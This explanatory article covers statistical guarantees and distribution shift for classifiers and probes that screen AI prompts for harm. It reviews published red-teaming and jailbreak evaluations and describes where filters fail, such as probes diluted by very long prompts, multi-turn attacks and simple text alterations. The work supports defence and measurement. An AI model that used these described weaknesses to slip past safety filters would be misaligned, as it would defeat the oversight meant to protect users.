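# Out-of-sample guarantees under distribution shift for deep classifiers used as AI safety filters

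## What is a guarantee on unseen inputs, and how does distribution shift break it?

An out-of-sample guarantee is a proven limit on how often a classifier will err on inputs that played no part in building or testing it. When the new inputs come from the same distribution as the test inputs, such limits are easy to compute and date back to the 1930s. Under distribution shift, that condition fails because the inputs a classifier receives in use follow a different distribution from its training and test data. Statisticians and optimization theorists have since proved limits that hold for every shift up to a chosen size, and the cleanest of these results concern linear classifiers. But the classifiers that screen AI systems' prompts and outputs for harm are now often deep neural networks, and it is not obvious that the proofs carry over to them.

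### Safety filters, scores and thresholds

A safety filter is a classifier that scores prompts or outputs for harm and blocks or escalates those above a threshold. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of filters against jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), describes a filter as a function that takes the user's prompt, the model's response or the model's internal features and returns "allow" or "block". Some filters are lists of rules, some are trained classifiers, and some are language models instructed to act as judges. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) covers filters built on several different transformers, the network design behind current language models. All of them end in a classification layer and a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a score between 0 and 1.

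The operator then has to choose a threshold, which sets the balance between two errors. The miss rate is the share of harmful inputs that the filter lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for such filters, misses expose users to unsafe content, while false alarms block safe content and make the service worse to use. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and sometimes the reduction is small relative to the increase. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) loosened each filter from flagging 1 of 71 harmless robot instructions to flagging 7, and the filters still missed between 13% and 62% of instructions whose harm was only implied.

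A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the input x by a fixed weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, giving the score w·x + b. The inputs that score exactly at the threshold t form a plane, and the distance from any input x to that plane is |w·x + b − t| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. This length is also the classifier's Lipschitz constant, the most its score can change per unit of change in the input. If ‖w‖ is 2 and an input scores 1 above the threshold, no change shorter than 0.5 can alter the classification.

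A deep network stacks many such layers with a nonlinear step between them, so its score may be nearly flat around one input and very steep around another. The score usually has a largest rate of change, but it is hard to compute. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that computing it exactly is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, a standard nonlinear step, which means that nobody knows an efficient general method. For text, somebody also has to decide what counts as a small change, because a prompt is a string of words and not a point in space.

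### Twenty misses in 3,000

Suppose a filter with a fixed threshold misses 20 (0.67%) of 3,000 harmful prompts that its developers held out of training. How high could its true miss rate be?

Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, answers by treating each prompt as the toss of a biased coin that comes up "miss" with probability p, the true miss rate. The number of misses in 3,000 tosses then follows a binomial distribution. If p were 1%, the expected number would be 30, and the chance of seeing 20 or fewer would be about 3.5%. Now lower p until that chance rises to 5%. In symbols, the bound is the largest p for which

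Σ (from j = 0 to 20) C(3000, j) · p^j · (1 − p)^(3000 − j) ≥ 0.05,

and the solution is p ≈ 0.97%. This is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound, which *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift* (2021) uses in the same form. Rounded up, the miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The 95% describes the procedure: over many fresh test sets, it would produce a bound below the true miss rate at most one time in twenty.

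Langford proves the bound for every classifier and every distribution, so it doesn't depend on the filter's internals. A linear model with ten weights and a network with ten billion get the same 0.97% bound from the same test result, although the difference between linear and deep classifiers matters a great deal under shift.

The exact calculation gives a much tighter bound when errors are rare. A common shortcut adds √(ln(1/δ)/2m) to the observed rate, where m is the number of test prompts and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. Here it gives 2.9%, three times the exact answer. For a filter with no misses, the exact bound is roughly ln(1/δ)/m, or 0.1% for 3,000 prompts. One of the thresholds in *Beyond Red-Teaming* equals the lowest score among the known harmful examples, which guarantees zero misses on them. With 100 such examples, the number in its evaluation set, the corresponding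 bound on new prompts is about 3%.

The bound holds only if developers commit to the filter before they see how it does on the test prompts. If they test 20 candidate filters and keep the best, they can still get a valid bound by dividing the 5% chance of failure among the candidates, but 20 misses then give a looser bound of 1.2%. (Conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from held-out data, is covered by a separate theorem.) The test prompts must also be independent draws from one distribution, which Langford calls the only unverifiable assumption in the model. Test sets of harmful prompts can easily violate this assumption. If the 3,000 prompts are 150 templates with 20 paraphrases each, and all 20 misses come from one template, the evidence is closer to 1 failure in 150, and the bound is about 3.1%.

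The bound applies to deployment only if the prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Suppose 5% of harmful prompts in use are of a new kind, and the filter misses half of those. Even if the 0.97% bound still holds for the other 95%, the overall miss rate could reach 0.95 × 0.97% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.4%. Missing half is plausible, since *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that the filter Llama Guard 3 missed 15% of one set of violations and 46% of another, at nearly the same false-alarm rate.

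### Four kinds of shift

A labeled prompt is a pair (x, y), where x is the prompt and y is its correct label, harmful or harmless. A distribution over labeled prompts has two parts, how often each prompt occurs and what its correct label is. Shifts are usually named for the part that changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the labeling rule does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a classifier that is trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons. For a filter, users might take up new slang or write in another language while asking for the same forbidden things. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) separately lists sub-population shift, where only the mix of groups changes. Suppose that 2,700 of the 3,000 test prompts belonged to common categories of harm and the filter missed 8 of them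 (0.3%), while the other 300 concerned weapons and it missed 12 (4%). If weapons prompts grow to half of the harmful traffic, the overall miss rate rises from 0.67% to about 2.1%, although every prompt is of a familiar type and the filter has not changed. A probe, a small classifier that reads a large model's internal activations, gets different inputs whenever developers update that model, even if users behave as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) saw one probe's false-alarm rate rise from 1.01% to 15.12% after such an update.

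Base-rate shift, also called label shift, changes how common harmful prompts are but not what they are like. It is the only shift under which the guarantee in the running example still holds, because the miss rate is calculated only over harmful prompts. It can still have large consequences for the operator. For example, a filter might receive a million prompts a day and have a miss rate of 1% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. If 0.1% of prompts are harmful, the filter lets through 10 harmful prompts a day and about 9% of its flags are correct. If 1% are harmful, it lets through 100 a day and half of its flags are correct.

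Concept shift changes the correct labels for some inputs, as when an operator rewrites its policy to forbid prompts it used to allow. If those prompts make up a tenth of everything the new policy counts as harmful, and the filter still passes all of them, its miss rate is at least 10% as soon as the policy takes effect. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls this the hardest type of shift for any learner, because the change happens outside the training data. Concept shift may also occur together with covariate shift. In an example from Sebastian Raschka's *Machine Learning Q and AI*, a spam filter trained in 2020 faces new phishing schemes in 2023 and possibly a new definition of spam.

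In adaptive shift, the filter itself changes the distribution. The textbook's example is a lender who notices that applicants in Oxford shoes repay their loans and applicants in sneakers do not. Once the lender acts on this, applicants start wearing Oxfords. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this by making the data distribution D(θ) depend on the deployed model's parameters θ. A test set from before deployment is therefore a sample from the wrong distribution, however carefully it was collected. A filter's users adapt by rewording a refused prompt and trying again. If each rewording were an independent draw from the test distribution, a 1% miss rate would give even odds of at least one success in 69 attempts. Real rewordings are not independent, and a user who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts.

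The natural response is to retrain on the new prompts, let users adapt, and retrain again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this loop converges if the training loss is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and if a small change in the model causes only a limited change in the data. If any of these conditions fails, the loop may never converge. A linear classifier with a standard regularized loss can meet the loss conditions, but a deep network's training loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem does not apply to deep networks.

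### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

A guarantee requires some restriction on the shift. The textbook chapter gives an extreme example in which the inputs stay the same but every label flips. Unlabeled data could not reveal this change, and a previously perfect classifier would be wrong every time. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, also say that reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible.

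Theorists therefore fix an ambiguity set, meaning all distributions within a chosen distance, the radius, of a reference distribution. The worst-case risk is the largest expected loss over that set. If P is the distribution of harmful test prompts and the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the worst-case risk at radius ρ is

sup { miss rate under Q : distance(Q, P) ≤ ρ }.

Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) trains a model to minimize the worst-case risk over distributions near P, instead of the average training loss. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, contrast this with the older field of robust optimization, which guards against the worst single outcome. The older criterion is useless for a filter already known to miss 20 prompts, because the worst single outcome is a certain miss. The worst distribution near P is more informative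 because it must keep most of its probability near where P has it.

How demanding a given radius is depends on which distance is used. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Hellinger distance depends on how much the distributions overlap. Its square is 1 − Σ√(p·q), where p and q are the two probabilities of each outcome, and it reaches 1 when the distributions have no outcome in common. Wasserstein distance is the least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other, which requires first choosing a distance between individual inputs. In the table below, which uses invented traffic of twelve-word prompts, the distance between two prompts is the number of words replaced.

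| Change in the traffic | Total variation | Hellinger | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slang versions of known requests, each with four words replaced, grow from 10% to 20% of prompts | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.4 |
| A tenth of the prompts switch to a language absent before, with all twelve words replaced | 0.10 | 0.23 | 1.2 |
| Every prompt acquires one misspelled word | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Total variation is the same whether an old group grows or a new one arrives, while Hellinger distance is larger for the new group. The measures differ most on the misspellings. No misspelled prompt is identical to an original, so total variation and Hellinger distance both take their maximum value, as they would if every prompt had been replaced with something unrelated. Wasserstein distance is one word per prompt, but this value depends entirely on the choice to measure distance by word counts, and replacing one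 word can turn a harmless question into a harmful one.

The distances also differ in which distributions they allow into the ambiguity set. As *Data-driven two-stage conic optimization with zero-one uncertainties* (2020) notes, a Wasserstein set of any positive radius includes distributions that give some probability to unseen outcomes, because a small amount of probability can be moved a long distance. A set based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another popular measure, excludes every outcome that has zero probability under the reference distribution. If the reference distribution consists of the observed test prompts, the set therefore excludes every new prompt.

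Someone also has to choose the radius. Li and colleagues explain that a small radius may leave the real deployment distribution outside the set, while a large one makes the result very conservative because it protects against so many distributions.

### A sample, a population and a single prompt

People use the word "guarantee" for three different claims about a filter. The 0.97% bound is one of these. It generalizes from 3,000 observed verdicts to all prompts from the same source, and more test prompts make it tighter.

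A distributional certificate extends a guarantee from one population to nearby ones. In Weber and colleagues' version, if Q lies within distance ρ of P, then the expected loss under Q is at most some number computed from ρ and P. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) similarly aims to bound the error in a new domain by the error in the old one and a measure of the shift. The simplest instance uses total variation distance. The filter missing a prompt is an event, so its probability can rise by no more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of harmful prompts. At a distance of 0.10, the 0.97% becomes a bound of about 11%. Testing more prompts would barely lower this bound, since nearly all of it comes from the shift.

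At a distance of 1, the same reasoning gives a miss rate of at most 100%. This bound is vacuous, meaning that it holds whatever the outcome. The misspelled traffic in the table gets this bound no matter how well the filter handles misspellings. A bound that isn't vacuous can still be of little use, such as a bound of 60% for an operator who can tolerate a miss rate of only 2%. Even a tight certificate applies to the actual traffic only if that traffic lies within the radius, which the proof assumes.

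A pointwise certificate is a proof that the filter's verdict on one particular prompt stays the same under a stated set of changes, such as the replacement of any two words. It does not show that the verdict is correct, so a harmful prompt that the filter misses can also have a certificate. Weber and colleagues use "pointwise" differently, to describe their bound as holding for one given model rather than for every model in a class.

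Pointwise certificates on a test set can be combined to bound the filter's miss rate on a population. Suppose that, of the 3,000 harmful prompts, the filter catches 2,400 with a certificate against any two replaced words, catches 580 without one, and misses 20. If users then replace at most two words in each prompt, the filter can miss only the 600 prompts without a certificate, or 20% of the sample. Allowing for sampling error raises the bound for the population to about 21%. This bound holds even if users choose the two words to evade the filter, but not for requests in a new language, which differ from every prompt in the test population by more than two words.

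## How much accuracy do safety filters lose on inputs unlike their training data?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, the loss ranged from none to nearly all of a filter's accuracy. In Google DeepMind's tests, a simple probe trained only on shorter prompts missed 14% of short requests for help with cyberattacks and 99% of such requests inside very long prompts. Another probe, also trained only on shorter prompts, missed 9% of the short requests and 3% of those inside very long prompts.

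Distribution shifts can be natural, constructed or adversarial. A natural shift occurs, for example, when a filter trained on one product's traffic is used on another's. Researchers construct shifts by assembling test prompts that differ from the training data in a chosen way. Adversarial shifts come from people or programs searching for inputs that get past a filter. Ordinary traffic contains few harmful prompts, so natural shifts provide evidence mainly about false alarms, and most of the miss rates below come from constructed or adversarial tests.

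### Training on some datasets and testing on others

Developers often test a filter on a random part of the data they collected for training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much this overstates performance on unfamiliar data. Fomin trained linear probes on the activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B, using 105,000 prompts (47% malicious) from 18 datasets. With random splits, the AUC, which is the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random harmless one, was 0.996. When Fomin instead held out each dataset in turn for testing, the AUC fell to 0.912, so the chance of ranking such a pair wrongly rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

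The loss varied widely around the average. Six of the datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare accuracy on each test set with and without training on the same dataset's training portion. Leaving that portion out lowered accuracy by 1.2 percentage points on one dataset and 25.4 on another.

The gap arises partly because the datasets are easy to recognize. Six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe could do well by learning what each dataset looks like. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. But there was also a gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Fomin also tried standard remedies, including adversarial training and giving some training examples more weight, but none closed the gap.

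Fine-tuned language models also lose accuracy on datasets they weren't trained on. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, built ARBITER, an eight-billion-parameter model that writes out a harmless and a harmful reading of each prompt before classifying it. They trained one version on each of three datasets and tested every version on all three. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of harmful prompts caught with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

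| Training data | AEGIS2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 71.8 |
| WildGuardMix | 81.9 | 89.1 | 68.0 |
| ToxicChat | 78.9 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

Scores are best compared within a column, because some test sets are harder than others for every filter. A version trained on different data scores 5 to 16 points lower than the version trained on matching data, with an average loss of about 10 points. ARBITER is comparatively robust, with the best score in five of six such settings against other filters trained on the same data. However, a lower F1 score does not show whether misses or false alarms increased. Some of the loss is probably concept shift, because the datasets come from groups with different ideas of what counts as harmful.

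Losses can be much larger when the type of input changes. *UniGuard* (2026) tests Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a small filter for prompts and responses, on three benchmarks that go beyond that task. The filter's F1 scores were 9.8, 4.3 and 56.7. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 40 to 49 points, so sending only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would give an operator little protection.

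### Long prompts and long conversations

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public account of a company testing its own filters under distribution shift. The Google DeepMind team trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed the probes Google has since deployed. Almost all of the 3,175 training prompts were short, and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns of conversation.

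They compared the probes with Gemini models that were simply told to classify the prompt. The table shows miss rates for five of these filters.

| Filter | Short attacks | Attacks in long prompts | Multi-turn attacks | Known jailbreaks | Automated red-teaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over the prompt | 14% | 99% | 63% | 70% | 48% |
| Attention probe | 10% | 88% | 36% | 2% | 43% |
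| Probe selected for further study | 9% | 3% | 26% | 2% | 42% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9% | 6% | 14% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 13% | 21% | 11% | 34% |

The linear probe fails on long prompts because it scores every token (a word or piece of a word) and averages the results. Suppose that 100 tokens of a harmful request score +2 each and 900,000 tokens of surrounding code score −1 each. The average is almost exactly −1, so the request has no visible effect. The selected probe instead averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so the surrounding text cannot dilute the request.

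Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely, because each extra window is another chance for one. The selected probe flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the linear probe. Another design that relied on maxima caught every long attack but flagged 44% of the long harmless prompts.

Training on long prompts also removed most of the loss. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, although the training cost 22 times as much. Both remedies required knowing in advance that long prompts would be a problem.

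The language models did better than the selected probe on multi-turn attacks and automated red-teaming, but Flash still missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 21% of the automated red-teaming attacks. No filter was best on every test. Kramár and colleagues conclude that robustness to distribution shift remains difficult for both probes and language-model classifiers. They got their lowest overall error by running the probe and sending the roughly 8% of prompts with uncertain probe scores to Flash, though the error bars on that result are wide.

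Google's researchers built the long and multi-turn tests. The last two columns of the table are adversarial, but the known jailbreaks came from an existing list and did not target these probes. The natural shift in the study is in harmless traffic. The team trained on real prompts from one Google product and tested on coding prompts from another, and the five filters in the table flagged between 0.2% and 1.05% of the coding prompts. These rates are low partly because the team counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a miss when it set the probes' thresholds.

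The samples also seem smaller than the published list suggests. The list includes 918 short attacks, 320 multi-turn attacks and 1,718 long ones, but the team removed long attacks that overlapped with its training data. Nearly all the published miss rates correspond to whole numbers of misses out of 431, 259 and 231. If those are the true sample sizes, the selected probe missed 7 of 231 long attacks, and the exact binomial bound on its miss rate is about 5.6%. The 17,108 jailbreak prompts are all variants of the same short attacks, so they are not independent.

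### Attacks collected from red-teamers

Anthropic has tested its filters on prompts written by red-teamers, people who try to defeat a system so that its developers can fix it. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes ways to detect requests for information about biological weapons with little computation. The team trained filters on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. They built about 4,000 of the harmful test prompts from a fixed set of dangerous questions, rewriting some in ways that never appeared in training. Another 2,500 came from red-teamers who had attacked an earlier filter.

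The better probes took almost no computation to run, and their performance fell between that of two dedicated classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much computation as the main model. Retraining only the main model's last layer worked about as well as a dedicated classifier that used 25% as much. These partly retrained filters had a much higher validation loss than fully trained classifiers with the same test performance, so a developer who chose between filters by validation loss could have picked the wrong one.

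Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn against relying on their held-out results until red-teamers have targeted the new filters. The red-teamers who wrote the held-out prompts were attacking different models and did not know that the probes existed, so their prompts were a sample of attacks on another filter. If attackers adapt to the filters, probes might compare less well with dedicated classifiers, because probes are part of the model under attack.

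*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) reports both kinds of test for filters against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. The held-out test used about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data. The team set each filter's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chats. An attack counted as successful if graders judged the model's answer harmful and the filter never flagged the exchange.

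About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best linear probe. It did better than a small external classifier and almost as well as one three times that size, which Anthropic had fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The fewest attacks succeeded when the probe was combined with the larger classifier, partly because the two made different mistakes. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

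This 1.4% for Anthropic's probe can't be compared directly with the 42% of red-teaming prompts that Google's selected probe missed, because the two teams used different attacks and different definitions of success. Requests for cyberattacks are also hard to separate from the legitimate security work they resemble.

In the adaptive test, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours against the finished system, which used a probe to screen every exchange and an external classifier to examine suspicious ones. They found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. An older system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts. The rate per thousand attempts fell from 0.019 to 0.005, but the lower rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the two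 systems were equally vulnerable and the attempts were independent, a result at least this favorable to the finished system would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

The evidence on false alarms is stronger because it comes from real traffic. Anthropic ran the finished system on production traffic in a trial deployment for a month beginning on December 1, 2025, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. If nearly all the traffic was harmless, the false-alarm rate was at most about 0.05%, and presumably lower because some flags would have been correct.

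Two earlier versions of the system had thresholds set so that they refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations. On production traffic, which is a natural shift from that data, one refused 0.073% and the other 0.038%. The shift happened to help the operator by lowering both rates, but it also made the rates differ by a factor of almost two when they had been identical on the calibration data.

### Tests by outsiders

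Google and Anthropic tested their own filters, while *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested filters that other companies sell or release for others to use. Its benchmark, BELLS, comes from CeSIA, a research center in Paris. The team ran the evaluations in January and February 2025, according to the accompanying post of the same name. The dataset has 990 direct prompts, divided equally into harmless, borderline and harmful, and more than 5,000 adversarial variants of them.

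Two products, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, detected 0% of direct requests in some of the most dangerous categories, including malware and weapons of mass destruction. LLM Guard detected some sophisticated jailbreaks well but caught none that used certain simple changes to the text. Some products flagged any question in a familiar jailbreak format, even a request for a hot chocolate recipe. General-purpose language models given a one-line instruction to classify the prompt did better overall than any specialized product.

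These zeros may not be due entirely to distribution shift. Prompt Guard's developers designed it to detect jailbreaks, so direct requests were outside its intended use. The sample was also small. The 330 harmful direct prompts covered 11 categories, or about 30 per category, and a filter that catches none of 30 could still have a true detection rate of up to 9.5%. The team tested only a handful of specialized products. Outsiders also rarely know what data a vendor trained on, so they cannot tell how much each test prompt differs from that data, only that the vendor did not choose the prompt.

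*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a successor benchmark, tested 33 systems from 17 developers on 1,400 direct prompts and 6,406 prompts for jailbreak detection. On direct requests, it found a much smaller gap between specialized filters and general-purpose models than the earlier benchmark had. The best specialized filters caught 93% to 96% of direct harmful requests, about the same as the best general-purpose models, with similarly low false-alarm rates. On jailbreaks, the general-purpose models still had the higher median detection rate on three of four datasets.

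The improvement may overstate how well specialized filters would do on unfamiliar requests. Waibl and colleagues took about 40% of the harmful direct prompts from established safety datasets, which some vendors may have trained on, and they left out borderline requests. They also excluded Anthropic's classifiers, which outsiders cannot install in their own systems, and attacks tuned to one model.

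### Shifts that nobody included

A fresh sample from a shifted distribution gives the same kind of guarantee as the 3,000 prompts in the running example, but only for that distribution. Google's sample of 231 long attacks gives a bound on the selected probe's miss rate for attacks built the same way, but not for multi-turn attacks, of which the probe missed 26%.

A certificate based on total variation distance would be vacuous here. Google's short attacks had fewer than 10,000 tokens and its long ones contained whole collections of code, so the two distributions share essentially no prompts. The linear probe, which missed 99% of the long attacks, would get the same certificate as the selected probe, which missed 3%.

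Each study left out shifts that another found important. Anthropic cut the exchanges in its held-out comparison to 20,000 tokens, while Google's worst results came from far longer prompts. Google's probes read only what users typed, not the model's replies. Unlike Shire and Kim, none of these studies kept a probe fixed while the underlying model changed. Monitoring may reveal a new shift, but only after the filter has started operating under it.

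Testing on many shifts helps if future shifts resemble the ones tested. Fomin merged two closely related datasets, which gave 17 to hold out one at a time. If future datasets were random draws from the same pool, one could say with 95% confidence that at most 16% of them would be harder than the hardest of the 17, because 0.84¹⁷ is about 0.05. Lowering the 16% to 5% would take 59 datasets.

Attackers do not choose their inputs at random, however, and a different group of attackers can change the result. Before building its final system, Anthropic offered bounties for breaking an earlier two-stage version. No participant found a single jailbreak that got the model to answer all the test questions in nearly full detail. Expert red-teamers outside the bounty program did find universal jailbreaks for that version, though with substantial effort, according to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues.

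## What has been proven for linear classifiers?

An exact formula gives a linear classifier's worst average loss over every distribution within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the data, including shifts that nobody thought to test. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015) derived it for logistic regression, a common way to train linear classifiers, in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (2017) extends it to other losses.

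### The worst-case loss

Let the label y be +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one, and set the threshold at zero. The margin m = y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right. The error jumps from 0 to 1 as the margin falls past zero, which makes it hard to minimize, so developers usually train on a smoother loss, such as the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−m)) or the hinge loss max(0, 1 − m). With either loss, lowering the margin by 1 raises the loss by at most 1.

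Suppose the average loss on a sample is L, and let Q be any distribution within Wasserstein distance ε of that sample. Then some way of moving probability turns the sample into Q, with an average move of at most ε. Moving an input by a distance r changes its margin by at most ‖w‖r, so its loss rises by at most ‖w‖r. Averaging over all the moves gives

loss under Q ≤ L + ε‖w‖.

This half of the argument works for any classifier if its Lipschitz constant replaces ‖w‖. The other half shows that some distributions come as close to the bound as one likes, and it depends on linearity. A linear score falls at the rate ‖w‖ in the same direction from every point, and it never levels off. An adversary can therefore take a tiny share of the probability and send it very far in that direction, gaining almost ‖w‖ in loss for each unit of distance. The worst-case loss is exactly

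sup { loss under Q : W(Q, sample) ≤ ε } = L + ε‖w‖.

For example, if the average loss is 0.10, the norm is 2 and the radius is 0.05, the worst-case loss is 0.10 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.20. With 3,000 harmful prompts in the sample, the adversary could move a single prompt 0.05 × 3,000 = 150 units and leave the rest unchanged. That prompt's score would drop by 2 × 150 = 300, which adds about 0.099 to the average loss. Moving a tenth of the prompt's probability ten times as far would bring the increase even closer to 0.10.

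Chu (2026), in *Concave Certificates*, notes that bounds based on the Lipschitz constant are tight for linear models but often conservative for others. A deep network may reach its steepest slope only in a small region, so there may be no distribution that attains the bound.

The same result follows from duality, which replaces the search over distributions with a search over a single number. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, give a general version. For a Wasserstein ball around P with fixed labels, it reads

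worst-case loss = inf over λ > 0 of { λε + E_P[ sup over x′ of ( loss(x′) − λ‖x′ − x‖ ) ] }.

Here λ is the adversary's penalty per unit of distance. If λ is at least ‖w‖, no move raises the loss by more than the penalty, so the inner expression is just the current loss at x. If λ is below ‖w‖, the adversary can make the loss exceed the penalty by any amount by moving far enough, so the inner expression is infinite. The minimum is therefore at λ = ‖w‖, which gives the formula again. With a deep network, we would have to find the x′ that maximizes the inner expression separately for each input, which generally has no simple solution.

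Statisticians already trained linear classifiers with regularization, which means minimizing the average loss plus a penalty c‖w‖, because large weights tend to fit noise in a small sample. According to the formula, this regularization is the same as DRO with radius c. A team that trained its filter with c = 0.05 has therefore minimized the worst-case loss at radius 0.05. But the certificate does not depend on how the filter was trained, since L + ε‖w‖ can be computed for any weights.

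### Conditions on the inputs and labels

The formula is exact only if inputs can lie anywhere in space. If every input has a length of at most 2, the adversary cannot move a prompt by 150 units, so the true worst case may be below 0.20, though the formula still gives a valid upper bound. The loss must also be convex and grow at most linearly with the margin. Under a squared loss, the worst case is infinite at any positive radius, because an adversary can make the average loss arbitrarily large by moving a small enough share of prompts far enough.

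The norm in the formula depends on how one measures the distance between inputs. If distance is Euclidean, ‖w‖ is the ordinary length of the weight vector. In general it is the "dual" norm, the most that the score can change when the input moves by one unit. For a classifier with 400 features and a weight of 0.1 on each, the Euclidean norm is 2. If distance means the largest change in any one feature, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, which is 40, because a move of one unit can change all 400 features by one unit each. If distance means the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute weight, 0.1. At a radius of 0.05, the three choices add 0.10, 2.0 and 0.005 to the loss, respectively.

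The derivation also moves inputs without changing their labels. For a miss rate, harmful prompts can therefore turn only into other harmful prompts, which rules out concept shift. If the sample contains both harmful and harmless prompts, fixed labels also rule out base-rate shift, because no probability can pass between the two groups.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues relax this condition by letting the adversary flip a label, which counts as moving the input a distance κ. Labels stay fixed when κ is infinite. They associate an infinite κ with the belief that the input fully determines the label and that no label was recorded wrongly, which they consider untenable in most applications. People who grade prompts for harm, for example, disagree about borderline cases.

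Flipping an example's label changes its logistic loss by exactly its margin, so the adversary gains most from the examples that the classifier gets right most confidently. Suppose that κ is 1 and that at least 5% of the examples share the largest margin in the sample, which is 5. With a radius of 0.05, the adversary can flip the labels of 5% of the examples and raise the average loss by 0.05 × 5 = 0.25, whereas moving inputs would raise it by only 0.10. The worst-case loss is now 0.35 instead of 0.20 for the same classifier and radius. The problem is still convex, so standard software can solve it.

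### From loss to miss rate

An operator wants to know the miss rate, and a bound on the average loss also bounds the miss rate. Every missed prompt has a margin of zero or less, so its logistic loss is at least ln 2, or about 0.693. If the average logistic loss is at most 0.20, the miss rate is at most 0.20/0.693, or about 29%. The hinge loss of a missed prompt is at least 1, so a worst-case average hinge loss of 0.20 would give a miss rate of at most 20%.

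Much of the 29% bound comes from converting logistic loss into a miss rate. Even at radius zero, a logistic loss of 0.10 gives a bound of 14%, while the filter in the running example missed only 0.67% of its test prompts. The adversary also chooses shifts that increase the logistic loss, which may add few misses. For example, moving one prompt 150 units away produces a huge loss but only one additional miss in 3,000.

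*Adversarial classification via distributional robustness with Wasserstein ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2022) shows that, on a finite sample, an adversary who can move prompts only a limited average distance causes the most misses by moving each one just far enough to cross the boundary, starting with the nearest. If every prompt is 0.5 from the boundary, an average movement of 0.05 is enough to flip 0.05/0.5 = 10% of them. Prompts that the filter already misses don't need to be moved. If the filter misses 20 of 3,000 prompts and every other prompt is 0.5 from the boundary, the worst-case miss rate on the sample is 20/3,000 + 10% = 10.67%.

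Real distances vary, and prompts near the boundary are cheap to flip. Suppose that the filter misses 0.67% of prompts, and that 1% lie 0.1 from the boundary, 4% lie 0.3 from it and the rest lie 1.0 from it. Flipping the two nearer groups costs 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.3 = 0.013. The remaining 0.037 flips another 3.7%, for a total of about 9.4%. Duality gives the same answer without any sorting:

worst-case error rate = inf over t > 0 of { εt + E_P[ max(0, 1 − t·d(x)) ] },

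where d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, or zero if it gets x wrong already. In this example the best t is 1, and the two terms are 5% and 4.4%.

Bounding the error rate directly can give a much tighter result than converting a bound on the logistic loss. If the weight norm is 2 and every prompt has a loss of 0.10, each prompt has a margin of 2.25 and lies 1.13 from the boundary. A budget of 0.05 can then flip at most 4.4% of prompts, while the conversion gives a bound of 29%.

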